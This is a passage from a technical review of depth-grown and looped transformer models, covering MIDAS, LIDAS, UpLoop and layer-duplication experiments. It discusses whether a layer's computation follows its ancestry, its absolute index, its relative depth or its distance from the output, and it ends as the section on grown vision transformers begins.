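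A model like Du and colleagues' 32-layer one, which stacks four copies of an 8-layer base, would allow a better test. The copies of base layer 4 are at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, but the relative-depth hypothesis predicts that layer 4's computation will be at layer 16, four layers from the nearest copy. A researcher could choose something the small model had already learned to do at layer 4, such as repeating a name from earlier in the text, and use activation patching to find it in the deeper model. An effect that peaked at layer 16 would be hard to explain by inheritance. An interleaved model grown from the same base would be a useful control, because its copies of layer 4 would start at layers 13 to 16. If the effect peaked at layer 16 in both models, depth would be a better explanation than the growth rule.

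## MIDAS and LIDAS: growth from the middle

MIDAS and LIDAS are rules for growing a model during pretraining by repeatedly copying layers and inserting the copies in the middle. Models grown this way provide the fullest evidence on where computations end up, because researchers later examined what the layers of the finished models do.

Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues introduced MIDAS ("middle gradual stacking") in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024). Kapl, Angelis and colleagues proposed a small variation, LIDAS, in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (December 2025), which is on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

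### Why copy the middle

MIDAS modifies gradual stacking, which adds layers in small steps by copying the last few onto the top of the model. Saunshi and colleagues had several reasons to think the top was the wrong place to add them.

A linear map can be fitted to predict what a layer adds to the stream from the stream entering that layer. In two trained BERT models, this worked much better for the first and last few layers than for the rest, so the layers at the two ends seem to do a different kind of work. But at each growth step, gradual stacking places copies of the last layers on top of the originals, so the originals, which used to prepare the output, must take over the work of middle layers.

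Training does not seem to have fully corrected this poor start. When Saunshi and colleagues compared the weights of blocks in a finished model grown by gradual stacking, the blocks were still very similar, especially towards the top.

They also trained a model in the style of ALBERT, which uses the same weights at every layer. They recorded the most active 1% of MLP neurons at each layer and measured how much these sets overlapped between layers. The overlap was highest among the middle layers, while the first and last layers differed from the others. Since the weights were all the same, the difference must come from the stream that reaches each layer, so weights alone don't determine what a layer does, at least near the ends of a model.

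### The two rules and the schedule

A growth step copies b neighbouring layers and inserts the copies directly after the originals. If the model has n layers before the step, numbered from 0, and s is the first layer copied, *Growing to See* gives the rules as

- gradual stacking: s = n − b
- MIDAS: s = b⌊(n/b − 1)/2⌋
- LIDAS: s = ⌈(n − b)/2⌉

MIDAS divides the model into blocks of b layers and copies the middle block. If the number of blocks is even, it copies the earlier of the two middle blocks. LIDAS copies the b layers at the exact centre, even if they span two blocks.

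Kapl and colleagues also number layers from 0, so a 24-layer model has layers 0 to 23. The layer numbers below follow this convention. Their models started with four layers and used blocks of four.

The schedule determines how long the model trains at each depth. With k stages and T training steps in total, stage i lasts

T_i = T · i^α / (1^α + 2^α + … + k^α)

A larger α means more training at the later, deeper stages. Kapl and colleagues set α to 1 and T to 170,000, so the six stages of a 24-layer model take 1/21, 2/21 and so on up to 6/21 of those steps. The full-depth model then trains for another 30,000 steps while the learning rate falls. The formulas give these growth steps:

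| Growth | Training step (rounded) | Layers copied by MIDAS | Layers copied by LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 layers | 8,095 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| 8 to 12 layers | 24,286 | 0–3 | 2–5 |
| 12 to 16 layers | 48,571 | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| 16 to 20 layers | 80,952 | 4–7 | 6–9 |
| 20 to 24 layers | 121,429 | 8–11 | 8–11 |

### Twenty-four layers descended from four

All 24 layers descend from the original four, and under both rules the ancestors repeat in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 from the bottom of the model to the top. At every growth step, an old layer either keeps its number or moves up by four, and a copy sits four places above its original. Every descendant's number therefore has the same remainder as its ancestor's when divided by four. For example, original layer 2 has descendants at layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22.

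After each insertion, the layers before the copies keep their index, and the layers after them keep their distance from the output. In the last growth step, layers 0 to 11 stay where they are, copies of layers 8 to 11 become layers 12 to 15, and the old layers 12 to 19 become layers 16 to 23. So the growth rule itself makes the lower part of the model match the absolute-index hypothesis and the upper part the output-anchored one. Each layer of the original four-layer model ends up with six descendants. The lowest is where the absolute-index hypothesis predicts, and the highest is where the output-anchored hypothesis predicts, as with whole-stack copying.

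Gradual stacking would also repeat the ancestors in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, but the rules differ in when the copies began to train independently. Under MIDAS, layers 20 to 23 separated from the rest at the first growth step and have been the last four layers since. The other 20 layers all descend from layers 0 to 3 of the eight-layer model. Under LIDAS, the first two and last two layers of the eight-layer model have one descendant each, and the middle four have five each.

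### Better at reasoning, but not at recall

Saunshi and colleagues compared the methods on a 24-layer model with about 1.5 billion parameters, using the same 500 billion tokens in the same order. With α = 2 and blocks of four layers, MIDAS reached a validation loss of 2.009 and gradual stacking reached 2.024. Ordinary training reached 1.996 but took about 24% longer than either.

The two growth methods used the same compute and produced the same order of ancestors. MIDAS's lower loss is therefore some evidence that the last layers work best if they stay last, but it doesn't show what those layers compute.

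The MIDAS model had a slightly worse loss than the ordinarily trained model but did better on tasks that supply the necessary information in the prompt. It averaged 29.0 on maths word problems, compared with 23.5 for ordinary training and 17.3 for gradual stacking. On the TyDi QA questions, it scored 35.5 with a passage containing the answer, while the ordinary model scored 31.4. When the models had to answer from memory, MIDAS scored 10.4 and the ordinary model 12.0. A model with 8 billion parameters also did better on word problems when grown by MIDAS, scoring 43.1 against 34.9.

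Kapl and colleagues repeated the comparison on SmolLM, a family of small models with a LLaMA-style design. They trained a 32-layer model with 360 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, and a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion. At both sizes, growing the model took about 77% of the compute of ordinary training. They also tested LN-Scaling, a change to the Norm step that is meant to make late layers more useful. The results for the larger size were:

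| Model | Loss | Questions from memory | Questions with a passage | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.96 | 18.61 | 29.57 | 13.75 | 34.84 |
| LN-Scaling | 1.97 | 18.63 | 29.11 | 11.00 | 44.38 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 18.50 | 28.80 | 16.07 | 40.88 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 19.08 | 29.84 | 18.59 | 47.34 |

The reasoning primitives are small artificial tasks, such as continuing a repeated list of words or working out the value of c after "a = 3, c = a". Both grown models did better than the ordinary model on these tasks and on word problems, and about as well on everything else.

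The gains on the primitives are less certain than they look in the table, because scores can vary between random seeds. Kapl and colleagues trained the smaller models twice, with different seeds. MIDAS scored 28.18 on the primitives in one run and 34.08 in the other, while the ordinary model scored 30.06 and 29.92. At the larger size, for which they report no second seed, MIDAS leads by six points, which is about the difference between its two runs at the smaller size. LIDAS beat the ordinary model in both runs at the smaller size, by one point and by seven.

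### Weak late layers and the depth score

One possible reason for the gains is that grown models make better use of their late layers, which do little in ordinary models. Csordás and colleagues compared each layer's output with the residual stream it is added to, in models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. Layers in the second half contributed much less than those in the first, with a clear change between the two halves. Skipping layers in the second half also had much less effect on later computations and the output.

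In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) report that late layers are also weak in Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models. They blame the common practice of putting the Norm step before attention and the MLP. This makes training stable, but they say it also makes the variance of the output grow exponentially with depth. A late layer then adds its output to a stream so large that the addition barely changes it. Their proposed remedy, LN-Scaling, divides the output of the Norm step by the square root of the layer's depth.

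The stream's size may increase less with depth in models grown from the middle. *From Growing to Looping*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that it increased much more slowly in a LIDAS model than in an ordinary one. If so, a late layer's output would have more influence in the LIDAS model than an output of the same size in the ordinary one.

Kapl and colleagues used the depth score of Csordás and colleagues to measure how far up the model the most important layers are. They choose a token in a text and remove one layer's contribution at that token and all earlier ones, but not at later ones. They then measure how much the model's output probabilities change at the later tokens. The layer's effect is the largest such change, averaged over texts. The depth score is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its effect.

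The score counts only information that attention carries from one token to a later one. A late layer that sharpens the prediction at its own token without affecting later tokens therefore adds nothing to it.

At the larger size, both grown models had higher depth scores than the ordinary one. *From Growing to Looping* gives 6.56 for the ordinary model and 8.72 for LIDAS on competition maths problems, and 5.93 and 6.99 on questions that require combining several facts. With layers numbered from 0, the centre of a 24-layer model is at 11.5, so even in the LIDAS model the average is well within the first half. In the smaller models, LIDAS did not score higher than the ordinary model on the questions that require combining facts.

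An increase of one or two layers in the score doesn't show that any particular computation moved up. The early layers could be doing what they do in an ordinary model while the late ones do more. Since every original layer has six descendants, the score can also average over several peaks, as in SOLAR.

### When the answer becomes readable

Kapl and colleagues trained a tuned lens for every layer of the larger models to see at which layer each model arrives at its answer. On a task of following variable assignments, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while both grown models kept improving up to layer 23, the last layer.

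The grown models' better final answers could explain part of this difference. The ordinary model scores 48.8 on this task, MIDAS 62.0 and LIDAS 68.8, so the grown models might match the ordinary one at layer 18 and gain the rest later. But Kapl and colleagues found the same pattern on LAMBADA, where the three models' final scores are within 1.4 points. The grown models' answers were relatively poor when read from earlier layers, while the quality of the ordinary model's answers levelled off much sooner.

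They also used 20 school maths problems to compare the five most likely next tokens at each layer with the five at the output. The lists overlapped less in the late layers of the grown models, so those layers were still changing the prediction. Results for the smaller models varied more. On LAMBADA, answers read from the grown models' layers were almost always wrong until the very last layers, but the pattern was less clear on the variable task.

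The grown models finish their predictions later, but these results don't show that late layers make them better at reasoning. The model with LN-Scaling had a lower depth score than the ordinary model and reached its best accuracy earlier, yet it scored 44.38 on the primitives, above both the ordinary model and MIDAS. Kapl and colleagues say that the gains from LN-Scaling disappear at the larger size, which is true of word problems, but on the primitives it gained almost ten points. Relying more on late layers is apparently not the only way to improve on these tasks.

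### Blocks that can change places

Kapl and colleagues then tested how much layer order matters. They swapped neighbouring runs of one, two, four or eight layers and measured accuracy on LAMBADA and on the variable task. Swapping single layers did little harm to any of the models, except near the input. With longer runs, the ordinary model lost accuracy quickly, while the grown models lost relatively little for runs of up to four layers. Swapping eight-layer runs in the middle reduced the ordinary model to chance, but the grown models stayed above it.

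Much of this tolerance comes directly from copying. Immediately after the last growth step, layers 8 to 11 were identical to layers 12 to 15, so swapping them would have changed nothing. The tolerance that remained at the end of training is more interesting, because by then the copies had trained separately for about 78,600 steps, or roughly 157 billion tokens at the batch size Kapl and colleagues used. Other pairs of neighbouring blocks had been separate for longer.

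Swapping runs of four layers also moves each layer by four places, so the ancestors stay in the order 0, 1, 2, 3. Reversing four consecutive layers breaks that order, and it harmed the grown models far more than swapping did. But the ordinary model tolerated reversals fairly well in its later layers.

MIDAS's performance dropped most when the reversed layers started at layer 6, 10 or 14. Each of these groups of reversed layers contains the last two layers of one block and the first two of the next. The large drops at every fourth layer suggest that the layers within a block have distinct roles and depend on the order in which they run. If the middle layers of a grown model were interchangeable, the starting point should have made little difference.

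### Four layers with different roles

To look for those roles, Kapl and colleagues divided the size of each attention output by the size of the residual stream. In the middle of both grown models, this ratio was lowest at the first layer of each block and rose to a peak at the last. The highest peak was at the last layer of the second-to-last block, which is layer 19 in the 24-layer model.

The direction of the attention output followed a similar cycle. In MIDAS, the cosine similarity between this output and the stream was about zero or slightly negative at a block's first layer, and rose to a small positive value by its last. A negative value means that the layer partly cancels what is already in the stream. In LIDAS, the cycle was less regular and the similarity never fell as low. In the ordinary model, the similarity stayed fairly flat across layers.

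Skipping one layer at a time showed which layers others rely on. Apart from the very early layers, the second layer of a block caused the largest changes in what the model computed for later tokens when it was skipped. The change was often greatest in the block's third layer.

Kapl and colleagues also tested for direct dependence by subtracting an earlier layer's output from the input of a single later layer. In MIDAS, the third layer of every middle block depended directly on almost all the layers before it. Kapl and colleagues suggest that each block's second layer prepares information and the third gathers it from across the model.

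The charts behind these findings show the largest change over all the texts and token positions tested, so a layer that draws on many earlier layers for just a few tokens could look the same as one that does so for every token. The reversal results also don't fit the suggested roles very well. Reversing the four layers of one block makes its third layer run before its second, while a reversal starting at layer 6 crosses a block boundary and keeps each block's second layer ahead of its third. If the step from second to third mattered most, reversing within a block should have done more damage, but MIDAS was more sensitive to reversals across the boundary. The step from one block to the next may be just as important, though no experiment tested this separately.

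### What happens with blocks of three

To check whether the four-layer cycle came from growth, Kapl and colleagues also grew 24-layer models three layers at a time. The attention contribution again peaked at the last layer of each block, which was now three layers long. In 32-layer models grown eight layers at a time, the cosine similarity was highest at the last layer of each eight-layer block.

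This comparison is the most informative for the three hypotheses. Layer 15 is the last layer of its block in the model with four-layer blocks and the first in the model with three-layer blocks. Both models have 24 layers, so layer 15 has the same index, relative depth and distance from the output in each. Yet its attention contribution is at a peak in only one of them. The layer's place within its block can explain this difference, while none of the three hypotheses can.

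That place also corresponds to the layer's ancestry. Layer 15 descends from layer 3 of the original model when the model is grown in steps of four, and from layer 0 when it is grown in steps of three. The simplest explanation is that a middle layer gets its role from the layer it was copied from and keeps that role through later training. This is the null result described earlier, in which a computation stays with its weights.

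### The weights record the order of copying

The weights support this explanation. For the larger models, Kapl and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the MLP weights of different blocks. The similarities were all close to zero in the ordinary model, but in the grown models the copied blocks still resembled one another at the end of training, as they had in Saunshi and colleagues' models.

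The pattern in LIDAS was symmetric around the centre of the model. In MIDAS, the central block was more similar to the blocks before it than to those after it. Kapl and colleagues attribute this to the way MIDAS chooses the earlier of two middle blocks. The table of growth steps makes the connection more exact by showing when each block of the MIDAS model was last identical to layers 8 to 11:

| Layers in the finished MIDAS model | Training step when last identical to layers 8–11 |
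|---|---|
| 0–3 | 24,286 |
| 4–7 | 80,952 |
| 12–15 | 121,429 |
| 16–19 | 48,571 |
| 20–23 | 8,095 |

Layers 4 to 7 separated from the central block later than layers 16 to 19, and layers 0 to 3 separated later than layers 20 to 23. If blocks become less alike the longer they train apart, the central block should resemble the earlier blocks more than the later ones, as Kapl and colleagues found. Under LIDAS, half the layers in each block separated in one order and half in its mirror image, so the earlier and later blocks should be about equally similar to the central block.

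So the similarity between two blocks seems to depend on how recently they separated. Because blocks repeat roles and continue to resemble each other, Kapl and colleagues described grown models as a relaxed form of looped models, which apply the same layers several times. Saunshi and colleagues had already suggested that this link explains why grown models reason better, and *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) supported this by finding a similar advantage in looped models.

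### Roles are not the same as computations

These experiments measured how much whole layers add, how much other layers rely on them and how well the model works without them. They did not follow a particular fact or circuit. Two layers might both gather information from many earlier layers but use it for different purposes. Their roles would then follow their ancestry, but the facts they help to recall could be in different places.

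It is also unclear whether the four roles existed before the model grew. Kapl and colleagues compared the final grown models with an ordinary model of the same depth, not with the shallower models they grew from. If attention contributions already rose from layer 0 to layer 3 in the four-layer model, the growth rule copied that pattern along the whole depth. If they didn't, the pattern must have developed later, perhaps because the copies started out alike and learned under similar conditions. Checking the models just before and after each growth step would settle this. All the experiments on roles used one family of models, with separate tests at two sizes.

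MIDAS and LIDAS make it unusually easy to follow a specific computation because they do exactly the same thing until the model has eight layers. With the same seed and data, they therefore share an eight-layer model that has already trained on almost 50 billion tokens. Suppose that model continues repeated lists of words mainly at layer 5. Under MIDAS, that layer's weights end up only at layer 21, while under LIDAS they have descendants at layers 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21. The relative-depth hypothesis predicts layer 17 in both models. An effect at layer 17 in the MIDAS model would be good evidence for relative depth, because that layer's weights separated from those of layer 5 at the first growth step. An effect at layer 21 would fit output anchoring, but we would also expect it if the computation had stayed with its weights.

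### The ends of the model are different

Layers near the input and output descend from the same four layers as the middle ones but behave differently, so ancestry doesn't fully explain what a layer does. Swapping layers near the input did much more damage than swapping middle layers. The largest attention contribution came just before the last block, which relied mostly on information the second-to-last block had gathered.

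The growth rules help explain why. Under MIDAS, layers 20 to 23 have been next to the output since training step 8,095, so they have had far longer to specialise in their position than any middle block has had in its own. Layers 0 to 3 have always been next to the input. The end layers therefore match the absolute-index and output-anchored hypotheses, but this isn't independent support for either, because the growth rule never moved those layers away from the ends.

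The ALBERT-style model provides some independent evidence that being close to the input or output can change what a layer does, regardless of which layer it was copied from. Its layers all have the same weights, yet the first and last used different neurons from the rest. The middle layers, which received more similar inputs, behaved much more alike. This may be why copied layers best keep their original roles in the middle of a grown model, where their position affects them less.

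## Repeating layers: looped models and copies without retraining

Once training has made the weights of a layer and its copy diverge, it is hard to tell whether the copy behaves differently because of its weights or its position. Repeating layers with identical weights helps separate these explanations. In a looped model, every pass uses the same weights, so any difference between passes must come from the residual stream. When someone copies layers in a finished model without training it further, training can't have moved any computation, so any change in the scores comes from running the copies.

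Layer numbers in this section start from 0, as in the previous one.

### Looped models as deep as a grown one

*From Growing to Looping*, published in February 2026, compares looped models with models grown from the middle. The researchers trained each model in this table on about 400 billion tokens, and each runs 24 layers for every token:

| Model | Layers with their own weights | Questions from memory | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
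|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 18.60 | 13.61 | 34.62 |
| LIDAS | 24 | 19.07 | 18.18 | 48.02 |
| Four layers, run six times | 4 | 15.10 | 3.35 | 33.84 |
| Twelve layers, run twice | 12 | 15.31 | 3.32 | 41.22 |
| Four layers, then four run four times, then four | 12 | 17.00 | 6.91 | 39.88 |

(The scores for the ordinary and LIDAS models differ slightly from those in the earlier paper.)

Looping can improve reasoning without adding weights. On the reasoning primitives, an ordinary four-layer model scored 16.58, while the model that runs four layers six times almost matched the ordinary 24-layer model. The looped model recalled fewer facts than the 24-layer model, probably because it has fewer weights to store them in.

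The researchers then examined the fully looped model, which runs four layers six times, and the looped model with separate first and last layers. Both used their late layers much as LIDAS does. They had higher depth scores than the ordinary model, their most likely next tokens kept changing in the late layers, and their answers on a variable-assignment task kept improving until later in the network. Their residual streams also grew more slowly than the ordinary model's, and the attention contribution rose and fell every four layers.

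That cycle is almost guaranteed in a looped model, because the same weights repeat every four layers. The differences between passes are more informative. In the fully looped model, layers 20 to 23 have the same weights as layers 0 to 3, yet the first pass works on raw token vectors and the last produces the prediction. What a layer does must therefore depend partly on the stream it receives, as in the ALBERT-style model that Saunshi and colleagues studied.

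The two looped models differ when layers change places. Swapping single layers in the middle did far more damage to the fully looped model than to the ordinary model or LIDAS, and so did swapping neighbouring pairs. The model with separate ends was about as robust as LIDAS. (Swapping neighbouring runs of four wouldn't test the fully looped model at all, since any two such runs are identical.)

The middle layers of the more robust model also share weights across four passes, so weight sharing alone can't explain the fragility. In the fully looped model, the same four layers have to parse the input, do the intermediate computation and prepare the output. The researchers suggest that growing a model from the middle avoids this by letting the first and last layers specialise. That is plausible, though the robust model also has three times as many distinct layers. Swapping layers in the model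 that runs twelve layers twice would show which difference matters, because it has as many weights as the robust model but no layers reserved for the start and end.

### One set of weights, two jobs

*UpLoop* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined growth and looping in a single training run. The model started with four layers, doubled to eight, then grew to 16 when the middle four were replaced with three copies of themselves. After about 44% of the training tokens, it began to run the middle four layers, 6 to 9, twice, so it had the weights of 16 layers but ran 20. The shallow early stages saved exactly as much compute as the second pass used later, so the total matched that of an ordinary 16-layer model. With 1.3 billion parameters, the looped model averaged 27.52 on 22 tasks, against 22.99 for the ordinary one.

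The copying steps imply that the original four layers repeat in order along the whole model, as in MIDAS and LIDAS. The shared block contains one descendant of each of those four layers.

Liang and colleagues used this ancestry to test which layers can do each other's work. In a model with 370 million parameters, they took the input of a layer in the shared block, ran it through a different layer, and used that layer's attention or MLP output in place of the original, rescaled to the same size. The loss rose by these amounts on average:

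| Substitute layer | Attention replaced | MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Same original ancestor | 0.0288 | 0.0545 |
| Different ancestor | 0.0985 | 0.0979 |

Layers with the same ancestor were better substitutes than layers with other ancestors, even though they are always at least four layers away and the others include the immediate neighbours. So ancestry seems to matter more than closeness in depth. This is better evidence than the repeating patterns in MIDAS and LIDAS, because both layers process the same input and only their weights differ. The substitutes still raised the loss, so the copies had also developed differences. The result is an average over ordinary text, so it is weak evidence about any one computation.

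In another experiment, Liang and colleagues did follow one computation. The prompt assigns values to five variables and then asks for the value of one. They blocked attention from the question to the correct value in all four shared layers, but during only one of the two passes. As a control, they blocked attention to an unrelated value instead. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, blocking the correct value in the second pass lowered accuracy by 14.5 percentage points relative to the control, but blocking it in the first pass did not lower it.

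The same four layers therefore did something in their second pass that they hadn't finished in their first. Ancestry can't explain the difference between the passes, because both use the same weights. The first pass may still read the value, with the second compensating when attention is blocked in the first. Blocking attention in both passes together would test this. Layers outside the shared block probably contribute too, since accuracy was still 75.0% with attention blocked in the second pass.

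This result nearly tests the three hypotheses. Suppose layers 6 to 9 already read the value in the 16-layer model, before looping began. In the 20-layer sequence, the absolute-index hypothesis predicts that the reading stays at positions 6 to 9, the first pass. The output-anchored hypothesis predicts positions 10 to 13, the second pass, and the relative-depth hypothesis predicts roughly positions 8 to 12, across both. Under that assumption, the blocking result would favour output anchoring. But Liang and colleagues analysed only finished models, so nobody knows where the 16-layer model read the value. Repeating the experiment on a checkpoint from just before looping began would need no further training.

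### Running a block twice without training

*From Growing to Looping* also reports the effect of running four of a finished model's middle layers again, with no further training. The grown models improved on several of the reasoning primitives, and their accuracy at copying lists of real words rose up to twofold. One extra pass gave most of the gain, two usually gave the highest accuracy, and further passes often lowered it. The ordinary model rarely benefited from the extra passes.

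The way the grown models were built may explain much of this difference. In the LIDAS model, layers 12 to 15 began as copies of layers 8 to 11, so layer 11 normally feeds layer 12, which resembles layer 8. When layers 8 to 11 are repeated, layer 11 feeds layer 8 itself, which is a fairly small change. In the ordinary model, layer 12 did not begin as a copy of layer 8, and layer 8 never received input from layer 11 during training.

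A hobbyist had already tried something similar on a much larger scale. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) describes searching for useful layer repeats in Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model from Alibaba. He ran the search on two gaming graphics cards, mostly in 2024. For each choice of a start layer i and an end j, the model ran layers 0 to j − 1, went back to layer i, and continued through the last layer. This gives 80 × 81/2 = 3,240 arrangements, or 3,241 with the original.

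Ng scored every arrangement on two quick tests. In one, the model had to answer 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of a 14-digit number, without writing out any steps. In the other, it read descriptions of social situations and had to judge how strongly a person would feel various emotions. The best arrangement repeated layers 45 to 51, giving the model 87 layers.

He applied this arrangement to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and submitted it to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, where it came first. He gives the changes as percentages. They must be relative to the original scores, because as percentage points they wouldn't produce his average. The last column converts them to points:

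| Benchmark | Score with layers repeated | Relative change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.5 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.6 |
| MMLU-PRO (exam questions) | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.2 |
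| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.1 |

The gains are modest, but they aren't simply a product of Ng's search, because he hadn't used any of these benchmarks to choose the layers. However, they come from one model, with no estimate of how much the scores vary. Ng published the work himself, as dnhkng, in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, where he explained that he had wanted to write a paper but started a blog instead.

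### From a good block to a "circuit"

Ng drew his scores as heat maps over i and j. On arithmetic, repeating almost any block that ended before about layer 60 seemed to help, while repeating only the very first layers or any of the last 20 hurt. The map for emotions was much patchier. Repeating a single middle layer usually made the model worse.

Ng concluded that the middle layers form circuits, runs of several layers that carry out a complete operation and are worth repeating only as a whole. In a later scan of another open model, GLM-4.7, repeating a block that started at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if the block ended between about layers 43 and 46. Ng took these limits to be the edges of a circuit.

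His follow-up post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, weakens that conclusion. He scanned the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B with 16 arithmetic questions and 16 social scenarios, then retested the 397 most promising arrangements on 120 questions and 139 scenarios. On the larger sets, repeating layers 26 to 33 raised the emotion score by 0.1009. Repeating layer 33 alone raised it by 0.0945, or 94% as much. A circuit that works only as a whole shouldn't give nearly all its benefit when one layer repeats, though Ng still sees a small core circuit here.

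The follow-up also shows how unreliable the small tests are. On the original 16 scenarios, no single-layer repeat raised the emotion score by more than 0.0131, so repeating layer 33 looked nearly useless, yet it looked very good on 139 scenarios. The sharp edges in a heat map based on 16 questions may therefore be partly noise, and with thousands of possible arrangements, some will look good by chance.

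The best blocks don't clearly support relative depth either. Layers 45 to 51 of the 80-layer model correspond to about layers 36 to 41 of a 64-layer model by relative depth, and to layers 29 to 35 by distance from the output. Ng's best blocks in Qwen3.5-27B fit the second range better. But the two models come from different generations and Ng chose the best blocks differently for each, so this is only weak evidence.

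### Gains from the first layers

Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found the most useful layers elsewhere. They copied what they call attention layers, one at a time, in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They tested the models without further training on ten tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks.

Adding one copy of a layer in the first 10% of the model raised the original model's scores by an average of 8.8%. Copying middle layers had mixed effects, and copying late layers usually hurt performance. In brief tests on larger models, adding one copy of the first layer raised scores by an average of 8.4% in Pythia 6.9B and 6.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. Eyal and colleagues think the first layers extract basic features that everything later depends on, and that a second pass refines those features.

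Part of the gain may be less impressive than it sounds. Very small models often do little better than guessing on tasks like these, so even a rise from 25% to 27% correct is a relative gain of 8%. Some of the tasks are also small, including one with 39 questions and another with 50.

These results conflict with Ng's finding that repeating the very first layers of Qwen2-72B made its arithmetic worse. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Ng mostly repeated whole blocks of layers, while Eyal and colleagues repeated single layers. Ng also says that in smaller models he never found one region that helped on every task when repeated. Even so, the conflict makes it hard to treat a gain from repetition as a sign of where the important processing happens, because that would place it near the input in Eyal and colleagues' study and in the middle in Ng's.

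In another version, Eyal and colleagues added a small network that mixes the output of the original layer with that of its copy, and trained only this network and a final classifier on two question-answering datasets. The copies then never lowered the score, even in late layers. But the mixing network gave much less weight to copies of deeper layers than to copies of early ones. Because this largely excluded the harmful copies, we can't tell from the result whether a late copy could have become useful.

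### Does the computation live where repetition helps?

When layers 45 to 51 of Qwen2-72B run a second time, layer 45 receives the stream from layer 51 instead of layer 44. This is the same kind of unfamiliar input that occurs at SOLAR's seam. Layer 52 then receives a stream that those seven layers have processed twice.

The change in the score therefore combines any benefit of the extra processing with the harm done by unfamiliar input. Even a slight benefit shows up when the harm is small, but a large harm hides any benefit. A heat map of good and bad blocks might therefore mainly show which layers tolerate unfamiliar input. Ng makes a similar point in the follow-up, saying that middle layers can repeat because their inputs and outputs are distributed similarly. KT's engineers had chosen which layers to copy in Mi:dm 2.0 for much the same reason.

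Tolerance explains why repeating a block does no harm, but not why it raises scores. A higher score needn't mean that the block contains the computation being tested. The second pass may add roughly the same output as the first, increasing the block's contribution to the residual stream. That could strengthen an answer that other layers computed, or shift the model's emotion ratings in a direction that happens to score better. Running the block once and doubling what it adds to the residual stream would test this. If the gain is the same, the second pass isn't contributing any new computation.

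Repeated layers may do useful work on their second pass that they didn't do on their first. In UpLoop, the shared layers had to read the variable's value on their second pass, but blocking them from reading it on their first pass made no difference. Similarly, layers 45 to 51 of Qwen2-72B might do arithmetic on their second pass that other layers do in the original model.

### Training the model with the repeat in place

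To reduce the problem of unfamiliar input, researchers can give the model some training with each choice of repeated block, using the same data each time, and then compare the blocks again. If the blocks had differed only in how well they tolerated unfamiliar input, this training should remove most of the differences.

*From Growing to Looping* reports an experiment of this kind. During the last 30,000 training steps, the researchers raised the share of mathematical text to 20% and had the model run one block of four layers a second time. They tried each of the six blocks in the 24-layer models, and these are the results for the two middle ones:

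| Model | Layers repeated | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 32.99 | 39.20 | 10.61 |
| Ordinary | 8–11 | 34.75 | 40.90 | 12.59 |
| Ordinary | 12–15 | 34.02 | 39.84 | 11.75 |
| LIDAS | None | 35.54 | 52.60 | 13.34 |
| LIDAS | 8–11 | 38.84 | 54.84 | 17.36 |
| LIDAS | 12–15 | 38.14 | 56.60 | 15.47 |

Without training, the ordinary model had rarely gained from repeating a block, but here it gained on all three measures. Unfamiliar input had probably been hiding some of the benefit. The middle blocks were still usually the best ones to repeat, so tolerance of unfamiliar input doesn't seem to be the only reason they do well. The ordinary model has no copied layers, so ancestry can't explain why the same blocks did well in both models.

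The differences between the two middle blocks are small. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, repeating layers 8 to 11 solved about 11 more problems than repeating layers 12 to 15 in the ordinary model, and about 25 more in LIDAS. On the reasoning primitives, repeating layers 12 to 15 did better in LIDAS. Training with the repeat also lets the model learn new uses for it. The experiment therefore shows where an extra pass is useful, which may not be where the original model did the computation.

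It also can't distinguish the three hypotheses, because both models have 24 layers. The smaller models in the same study have 32. If layers 8 to 11 are the best ones to repeat in a 24-layer model, then for a 32-layer model the absolute-index hypothesis predicts layers 8 to 11 again, relative depth predicts about layers 11 to 15, and output anchoring predicts layers 16 to 19. Trying every block in the 32-layer models would be a reasonable first test, though those models are also narrower.

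Activation patching in the unmodified model, between two arithmetic questions with different answers, would test Ng's claim more directly, because every layer would run once, in its normal order, on fairly ordinary input. If the answer depended mainly on what layers 45 to 51 added to the residual stream, that would be good evidence that they do the arithmetic. If it depended mainly on other layers, repeating layers 45 to 51 must help for some other reason.

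## Grown vision transformers: do the traces of copying last?

In language models grown by MIDAS and LIDAS, the middle layers had roles that matched their ancestry. But those models trained at full depth for only about two thirds as long as they had spent growing, so the roles might have faded with more training. *Growing to See*, an October 2026 study of image models by some of the same researchers, provides the most direct check. It trained a grown model at full depth for 13 times as long as its growth had taken.

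A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. One extra token, called CLS, collects information about the whole image. The layers work much as they do in a language model, except that every patch can attend to every other patch. Layer numbers start from 1 again in this section.

### The models and their baselines

The study covers two kinds of model. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in images with three quarters of their patches hidden. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a smaller decoder reconstructs the missing pixels. DINOv3, from Meta, learns by self-distillation. A student network learns to match a teacher's output for different crops of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

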